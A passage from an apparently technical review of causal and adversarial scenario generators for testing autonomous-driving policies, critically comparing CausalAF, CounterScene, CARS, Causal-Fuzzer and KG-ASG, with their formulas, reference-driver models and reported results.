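KE:SAI trained the policy on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day, on one machine with eight graphics processors. With the same weights for all six benchmarks, the policy performed about as well as the best published policies trained only by imitating people. Introducing the target points late worked better than supplying them from the start with the same computing budget. That comparison shows that the order of training affects driving scores, but it doesn't measure the copycat problem. A tester could measure that by keeping the images fixed, changing the reported speed slightly and checking whether the policy still brakes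 for the car ahead.

### Testing a policy trained against an adversary

None of these five methods used adversarial scenarios for training. CausalVAD, CausalDrive and the KE:SAI policy learned from recorded driving, and GABRIL learned from people driving in CARLA. Huang and colleagues used Bench2Drive's training clips, which include difficult merges and emergency braking, but no program had searched for situations where their policy would fail. The evidence is therefore about driving models in general and bears only indirectly on adversarial training. A policy trained on thousands of attacks might attend more closely to the vehicles that threaten it, or it might overreact to every vehicle nearby.

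The removal test would suit a policy trained with a generator like CAT, because the vehicle steered into the car's path is already identified. A tester could delete that adversary and rerun the scene, and the policy should go back to driving normally. Deleting a distant bystander instead should leave the policy's response to the adversary unchanged. The tester can also run both versions to the end to see whether the deleted vehicle would have affected the outcome, so the labels need not rely on guesses. If a policy trained with CAT kept braking after the adversary was removed, while a policy trained on ordinary traffic did not, its lower crash rate would be partly due to general caution in such places.

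## Generators that model which behaviour caused the crash

Deleting the adversary shows that the crash would not have happened without it, which is expected when a program put the adversary there. A better explanation would identify the behaviour that made a safe scene dangerous, or establish whether the ego vehicle could have handled it. Several research groups have tried to build such explanations into the generator.

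### Drawing the graph first

CausalAF, the generator behind the parked-van example, works from causal graphs that people draw in advance. Ding and colleagues drew one for each of three situations, which they took from American and European lists of common pre-crash situations:

- **Intersection.** A traffic light influences both the ego vehicle and another car. The other car runs the red light and the two collide.
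- **Crossing.** This is the parked-van example.
- **Highway.** The ego vehicle changes lanes to pass a stationary car, which hides a vehicle coming the other way.

Each scene can also contain irrelevant vehicles, which have no arrows in the graph.

The generator builds a scene one object at a time. For each new object, a neural network picks a type, such as a pedestrian or a vehicle, and then sets its position, speed and action. Two masks make these choices follow the graph. The order mask allows only types whose causes are already in the scene, so in the crossing graph the ego vehicle can't appear before the parked vehicle. The visibility mask applies when the network sets the new object's motion. It blanks out every existing object that has no arrow to the new one, so the network takes account of the parked vehicle when it places the ego vehicle but ignores the irrelevant ones. With both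 masks, the probability of a scene becomes a product,

$$p(\text{scene} \mid G) = \prod_j p\big(X_j \mid \text{PA}_j(G)\big),$$

where $X_j$ is object j with its motion, and $\text{PA}_j(G)$ is the set of objects with arrows into it in the graph G.

The collision objective scores a scene 1 if the closest distance between the ego vehicle and another object falls below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The training program samples scenes, simulates them and raises the probability of the choices that led to a score of 1. The score doesn't depend on why the crash happened, so the graph's only role is to narrow the search.

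CausalAF's masks narrow the search considerably. Its scenes ended in a crash 98% of the time at the intersection, 83% at the crossing and 91% on the highway. Without the masks, the same network's crash rates were 29%, 35% and 53%. Its performance also got worse as Ding and colleagues added irrelevant vehicles, while CausalAF's held steady.

These figures show that a correct graph helps, but the researchers designed the tests so that the graph would be correct. The ego vehicle followed a fixed rule and braked whenever its sensors detected an obstacle ahead. Ding and colleagues explain that a crash was therefore impossible unless something blocked a sensor's view and the remaining distance was too short for braking. They made blocked views a condition for crashing in the simulator, and then gave the generator graphs in which blocked views matter. The generator was given the structure of the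 mechanism that makes a scenario risky and learned only the positions and speeds that make it work, although the paper describes CausalAF as learning the mechanism itself.

### Training on CausalAF's scenes

Ding and colleagues also used the scenes to train driving policies with four reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained one version of each policy on ordinary scenes and another on CausalAF's, then tested both on scenes from four sources. Two of the sources were earlier generators, *Learning to Collide* and MMG, which aims for variety. These are the collision rates at the intersection for one of the algorithms, soft actor-critic:

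| Source of test scenes | Trained on ordinary scenes | Trained on CausalAF's scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| *Learning to Collide* | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| MMG | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| CausalAF | 0.91 | 0.08 |

The other algorithms and situations gave similar results. After training on CausalAF's scenes, the policies crashed in 7–16% of new scenes from CausalAF and in at most 6% of those from the other two generators.

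The fall from 0.91 to 0.08 is mainly evidence that a policy can learn to handle the generator it trained against. The middle rows are better evidence, because the policy had not trained against those generators, but every test used the same simple two-dimensional simulator and the same three situations. Ding and colleagues did not train a policy on scenes from *Learning to Collide* or MMG, so the improvement may come from training on dangerous scenes of any kind rather than from the causal graph. They also report only collisions, so a policy that had learned to creep along, or to stop whenever something was parked nearby, could have scored just as well.

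According to the paper's theorem, if two graphs differ by one arrow, the one closer to the truth will produce crashes with a higher probability once training has converged. The proof assumes that each object's true causes give the best results for it, and that results worsen as the assumed causes move further from the true ones. It then multiplies the probabilities for all the objects, so the theorem is these assumptions restated for the scene as a whole. An engineer who tried several graphs and kept the one that caused the most crashes would be relying on the same assumptions. The paper reports no trial of competing graphs, and two different graphs can fit the same crashes.

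Ding and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it assumes the human-drawn graph is always correct, which may not hold in complicated scenarios. A missing arrow would be hard to notice. For example, the crossing graph has no arrow from the parked vehicle to the pedestrian, and the visibility mask prevents the network from learning one.

### Removing the margin that kept a scene safe

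CounterScene starts from a recorded scene that ended safely and doesn't need a new graph for each situation. Jing and colleagues assume that someone's behaviour kept the scene safe. For example, a driver on a side road may have waited for the ego vehicle to pass. The program looks for that driver and generates a version of the scene in which the driver doesn't wait.

To find the driver, it takes the recorded path of each vehicle and locates the point where that path comes closest to the ego vehicle's, even if the two were there at different times. If the vehicles were travelling in clearly different directions, it treats the encounter as an intersection conflict and scores it as

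$$s = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{\Delta t + 0.5},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is their relative speed in metres per second and Δt is the number of seconds between their arrivals at the point. The highest score marks the vehicle to change.

Suppose one vehicle has a relative speed of 10 m/s and misses the ego vehicle by 1.5 seconds. Its score is 10/(1.5 + 0.5) = 5. Another has a relative speed of 6 m/s but misses by 0.5 seconds, so its score is 6/(0.5 + 0.5) = 6, and the program selects it.

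What Jing and colleagues call causal identification is a hand-written measure of how fast and how narrow a miss was. The result can depend on the constant 0.5, for which they give no causal justification. In the example, any constant above 1 would make the program choose the first vehicle instead. Other thresholds also affect the result, such as the rule that vehicles are following one another if the cosine of the angle between their directions exceeds 0.8. The program ranks every qualifying intersection conflict above every following conflict, so a slow car that crosses the ego vehicle's path four seconds later can outrank one that is closing fast from behind.

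The formula also gives the same score whichever of the two vehicles gave way. If the ego vehicle kept the scene safe by braking to let the other car through, the program still selects the other car. A direct test would be to change each nearby vehicle's behaviour in turn, simulate the results and check which change led to a crash. That would take more computation, but it would measure the effect that the score is supposed to represent.

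Once the program has chosen a vehicle, a diffusion model generates new traffic while a guidance term removes the vehicle's safety margin. One part of the term draws the vehicle towards the conflict point. Another shrinks the target time gap in the second half of the process:

$$\Delta t' = \Delta t\,(1-p), \qquad p \ge 0.5,$$

where p rises from 0 to 1. A gap of 1.5 seconds becomes 0.75 seconds at the halfway point, 0.3 seconds at p = 0.8 and nothing at the end. A penalty on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, keeps the motion smooth. The guidance alters only the chosen vehicle, and the traffic model moves the others in response.

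The traffic model contains what Jing and colleagues call a causal interaction graph. It receives features such as relative position and time to collision for each pair of vehicles, and learns how strongly to connect the two vehicles as it is trained to reconstruct recorded traffic. This training rewards accurate prediction, so the graph can reflect confounding in the recordings.

In 100 scenes from nuScenes, CounterScene produced collisions in 22.7% of runs lasting eight to ten seconds, compared with 12.3% for CCDiff, an earlier diffusion generator. Its traffic also stayed closer to the recordings, with an average deviation of 1.88 metres, compared with 2.09 for CCDiff. Jing and colleagues call CCDiff the strongest baseline, although STRIVE had a higher collision rate (15.3%), with a larger deviation (2.72 metres). When they ran the generators on another data set, nuPlan, without retraining,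 CounterScene and CCDiff both had a collision rate of 40.2% after seven seconds, and CounterScene again stayed closer to the recordings.

The most informative experiment kept the traffic model and guidance the same and changed only how the program picked the vehicle. The "causal" score led to collisions in 11.0% of runs and a random pick in 10.0%. With 100 scenes and two run lengths, that is a difference of about two crashes in 200 runs. Removing the gradual reduction of the time gap had a much larger effect, lowering the rate from 11.0% to 7.5%. The score did improve realism, with traffic deviating from the recordings by 0.72 metres, compared with 1.02 metres for a random pick. This makes sense because a vehicle that has just missed the ego vehicle needs only a small change to hit it. The score therefore seems useful for finding crashes that need little editing, whether or not it identifies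 causes.

### Replacing the ego vehicle's driver

Jing and colleagues change what the other driver did. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, change what the ego vehicle did. Their system, CARS, generates a crash, keeps the adversary's path exactly as it was and runs the scene again with a careful reference driver in the ego vehicle. If that driver avoids the collision, the crash is an attributable collision. In symbols,

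$$\mathbb{I}_{\text{attr}}(\mathcal{T}) = \mathbb{I}\big[\,C(\xi_{\text{ADS}}(\mathcal{T})) = 1 \;\wedge\; C(\xi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{T})) = 0\,\big],$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the adversary's path, $\xi_{\text{ADS}}$ is the run with the automated driving system under test, $\xi_{\text{ref}}$ is the run with the reference driver, and C is 1 if a run contains a collision.

This question is a counterfactual in the strict sense, and if the answer is yes, the ego vehicle's response was a cause of the crash. The adversary's change of path was also a cause, since its original, harmless path would have prevented the crash too. The test focuses on the ego vehicle's response because engineers can change it and regulators have specified how well a driver should respond.

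### The careful driver of UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, originally applied only on motorways, below 60 km/h and without lane changes (*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, 2023). In 2022 the UN's vehicle forum adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

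The regulation, as reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, requires the system to minimise risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could in conditions without a more specific rule. For cut-ins, the regulation sets a more exact test, which applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

Turning this standard into a simulated driver requires numbers. In the simplest version that *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes, the driver reacts after 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Suppose a vehicle cuts in while travelling 12 m/s slower than the ego vehicle, and then holds its speed. The reference driver closes

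$$12 \times 0.35 + \frac{12^2}{2 \times 6} = 16.2 \text{ metres}$$

before matching the other vehicle's speed, so it needs a gap of more than 16.2 metres. If the policy under test brakes equally hard but reacts a second later, it needs 28.2 metres. Cut-ins at less than 16.2 metres defeat both drivers, and above 28.2 metres neither crashes. Only the crashes in between are attributable to the policy.

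Xiao and colleagues use a less abrupt reference driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes gently when a situation might become dangerous and harder as it does. The modelled driver has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, a comfortable braking rate of 4 m/s² and a maximum of 6 m/s². Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at a steady 15 m/s and a vehicle ahead is moving into its lane at 10 m/s. By the model's equations, the reference driver brakes at about 2.2 m/s² when the distance between them is 30 metres and at 4 m/s² when it is 20 metres. It exceeds the comfortable rate only below about 7 metres.

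They also check the results against a Japanese industry model of the careful driver and against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed the latter in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. It requires a car to prepare for reasonable worst cases, such as the car in front braking hard, but not for every conceivable one, because preparing for all of them would make driving impossible.

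The choice of reference driver will matter beyond lane keeping. In June 2026 the UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). WAM expected the regulations to enter into force in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

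### Which crashes pass the test

CARS picks its adversary with a trained classifier, which scores every nearby vehicle ten times a second and can switch to a different adversary as the traffic changes. A diffusion model refined by reinforcement learning drives the adversary. Xiao and colleagues compared CARS's crashes with those from three other generators, including Bezier-CAT, a rule-based method inspired by CAT. The number of crashes for each row except CARS's can be calculated from the percentages and counts in the paper.

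| Generator | Crashes | Attributable, Fuzzy Safety Model | Attributable, Japanese model | Attributable, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | about 410 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |
| Bezier-CAT | about 570 | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| SafeSim | 29 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

The last column gives the average share of time steps in which the adversary exceeded a limit on acceleration, jerk or sideways acceleration. STRIVE's 7.3% shows how misleading raw crash counts can be, because the main reference driver would also have crashed in more than nine in ten of STRIVE's collisions. SafeSim's figure is much less certain because it rests on only 29 crashes, 13 of them attributable. Sampling error alone makes anything from about 28% to 62% plausible.

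The reward CARS gives its adversary has no term for the reference driver, although the paper describes the adversary as trained to cause attributable crashes. It rewards the adversary for approaching the ego vehicle, lining up with it and hitting it, and penalises it for taking time. The reference driver is used afterwards, to classify the crashes. CARS's high share of attributable crashes probably comes from how gently its adversaries move. Their peak acceleration averages 2.3 metres per second squared, compared with 6.1 for STRIVE's, and a slower attack gives a careful driver more time to react. When Xiao and colleagues gave the diffusion model a simpler output that could represent only one kind of manoeuvre at a time, the attributable share fell to 45.2% and infeasible motion rose to 27.40%, although the reward had not changed.

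The share of attributable crashes also depends on the driving system under test. If a system avoided every crash that the reference driver avoids, none of its remaining crashes would be attributable, however good the generator was. CARS's 88.7% is therefore as much a result of the tested planner's weakness as of the adversary. The share was 86.0% with a different type of planner, but Xiao and colleagues did not test a commercial system.

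All three reference drivers avoid 73.8% of CARS's collisions, and none avoids 2.2%. They disagree on the remaining 24%, or about 98 crashes, so whether the ego vehicle should have avoided those depends on which model of a careful driver one chooses. Xiao and colleagues sensibly report these disagreements instead of averaging across the three drivers.

The attributable share under the main reference was 76.4% on Chinese highways and fell to 57.5% when tested without retraining in a German roundabout. This is partly because the reference driver can only brake. In the second run, the ego vehicle follows its original path and the reference controls only its speed, so a crash that a small swerve would have prevented doesn't count as attributable. Braking alone is less likely to prevent a crash on a roundabout, where vehicles approach from the side.

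Xiao and colleagues conclude from this restriction that 88.7% is a lower bound on the share of crashes that some driver could have prevented. That follows if the adversary's path stays fixed, but a fixed path also makes escape easier. In the first run, the adversary steered in response to the ego vehicle. In the second, it repeats the same path, so a reference driver may avoid the crash just by arriving slightly later. An adversary that could adjust would hit some of these drivers.

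CARS also couldn't yet classify the parked-van crash. All its road users are vehicles, and the Fuzzy Safety Model's equations use the adversary's true position without checking whether anything blocks the view. A reference driver who could see through the van would brake in time, so the crash would look like the policy's fault. Even for an ordinary cut-in, an attributable result doesn't show what went wrong in the policy. The policy may have failed to detect the other vehicle, predicted that the vehicle would stay in its lane, or judged the gap to be safe.

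### A graph from logs and a culprit by rule

Ding and colleagues had suggested discovering causal graphs from data. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this in Causal-Fuzzer, which tests Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

After each simulated drive, the program converts the log into 39 yes-or-no variables. It divides the area within 50 metres of the ego vehicle into 32 zones and records which ones contain another vehicle. Five more variables record whether the ego vehicle is speeding up, slowing down, turning left, turning right or holding steady, and two record whether it or another vehicle caused a collision. An algorithm called LiNGAM then estimates which variables influence which others. The program prioritises scenes that produce new combinations of estimated causal links, and it is more likely to change the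 vehicles with the largest estimated effects. In one scene, a car in the next lane has an estimated effect of 0.73 and a car on the opposite side of the road has one of 0.04, so the program mostly changes the first.

In ten-hour runs, Causal-Fuzzer found an average of 98.4 violations, compared with 42.4 for the best competing method. When it changed vehicles at random rather than using its causal graph, it found 52.6. The graph is useful for deciding what to change, but its arrows could still be wrong. LiNGAM assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus continuous random noise, which can't be literally true of variables that are only 0 or 1. The checks in the paper compare the graphs with the logged data or test whether the estimates hold when that data is changed slightly. Removing a vehicle from the simulation and running the drive again would test an arrow directly.

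KG-ASG ensures that every crash has a single culprit. Wang and colleagues built a knowledge base of crash types and used it to fine-tune a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,500 examples. Given a scene, the model chooses a type of collision, one primary adversary and up to two supporting vehicles. The supporting vehicles may block the ego vehicle's escape or pressure it from behind, but the program rejects any scene in which they hit the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle avoids the attack, the program adjusts the scene and tries again, up to five times. For example, it may delay the threat if the ego vehicle braked early.

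In 92.2% of scenes in which the ego vehicle replayed a recorded path, the primary adversary caused the collision without any other collision or traffic violation. No scene had more than one collision. KG-ASG therefore avoids the confusing pile-ups that Wang and colleagues criticise, but it defines the cause as the vehicle that made contact. If a supporting vehicle blocked the only free lane, removing either vehicle might have prevented the crash. KG-ASG also has no reference driver, and vehicles that close off escape routes could easily produce crashes that no careful driver would avoid.

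### Where the causal structure ends up

The five systems use the language of causes for quite different things, and most of the structure comes from their designers.

| System | Where the causal structure comes from | Could data correct it? | Does a driving policy acquire it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAF | Researchers draw a graph for each situation | Not in the current method, which treats the graph as fixed | The policies train on the scenes but never receive the graph |
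| CounterScene | Researchers write the score; the traffic model learns connections from recordings | The connections, yes; the score, no | No policy trains on the scenes |
| CARS | A regulation and its driver models define the comparison | Only if researchers refit the reference driver to human driving | No policy trains on the scenes |
| Causal-Fuzzer | An algorithm finds arrows between variables that researchers define | Yes, each drive produces a new graph, but only over those variables | Apollo stays unchanged |
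| KG-ASG | A knowledge base and a language model trained on it assign the roles | Feedback changes the attack, not the knowledge base | No policy trains on the scenes |

Causal-Fuzzer is the most open to correction, but its graph still lacks any cause that its designers left out. For example, it has no variable for a blocked view, so it represents a car hidden behind a lorry the same way as a car in plain sight. CARS needs less correction because it bases its main judgement on rerunning the simulation, not on an assumed graph. Its weak point is its standard of careful driving, because crash data alone can't determine how careful a driver ought to be.

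Only the CausalAF experiments trained a driving policy on the generated scenes, and they don't show whether the policies learned to slow down for blocked views or for any parked vehicle. This would be easy to test, because the graph identifies the parked vehicle as the object to move.

CARS suggests that causal information could also be passed to a policy by penalising only attributable crashes in training, which Xiao and colleagues did not try. In the invented example of the swerving lorries, unavoidable crashes taught the policy never to overtake. If the reference driver also crashed in those scenes, the policy would not be penalised, and overtaking would again be worthwhile.

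This could reduce the excessive caution that adversarial training tends to produce, but it could also remove useful caution. Real lorries do sometimes swerve, and a policy that wasn't penalised for crashes it couldn't avoid by braking would have little reason to pass quickly or leave extra room. Weighting these crashes by their real frequency, instead of ignoring them, would still give it a reason to do so.
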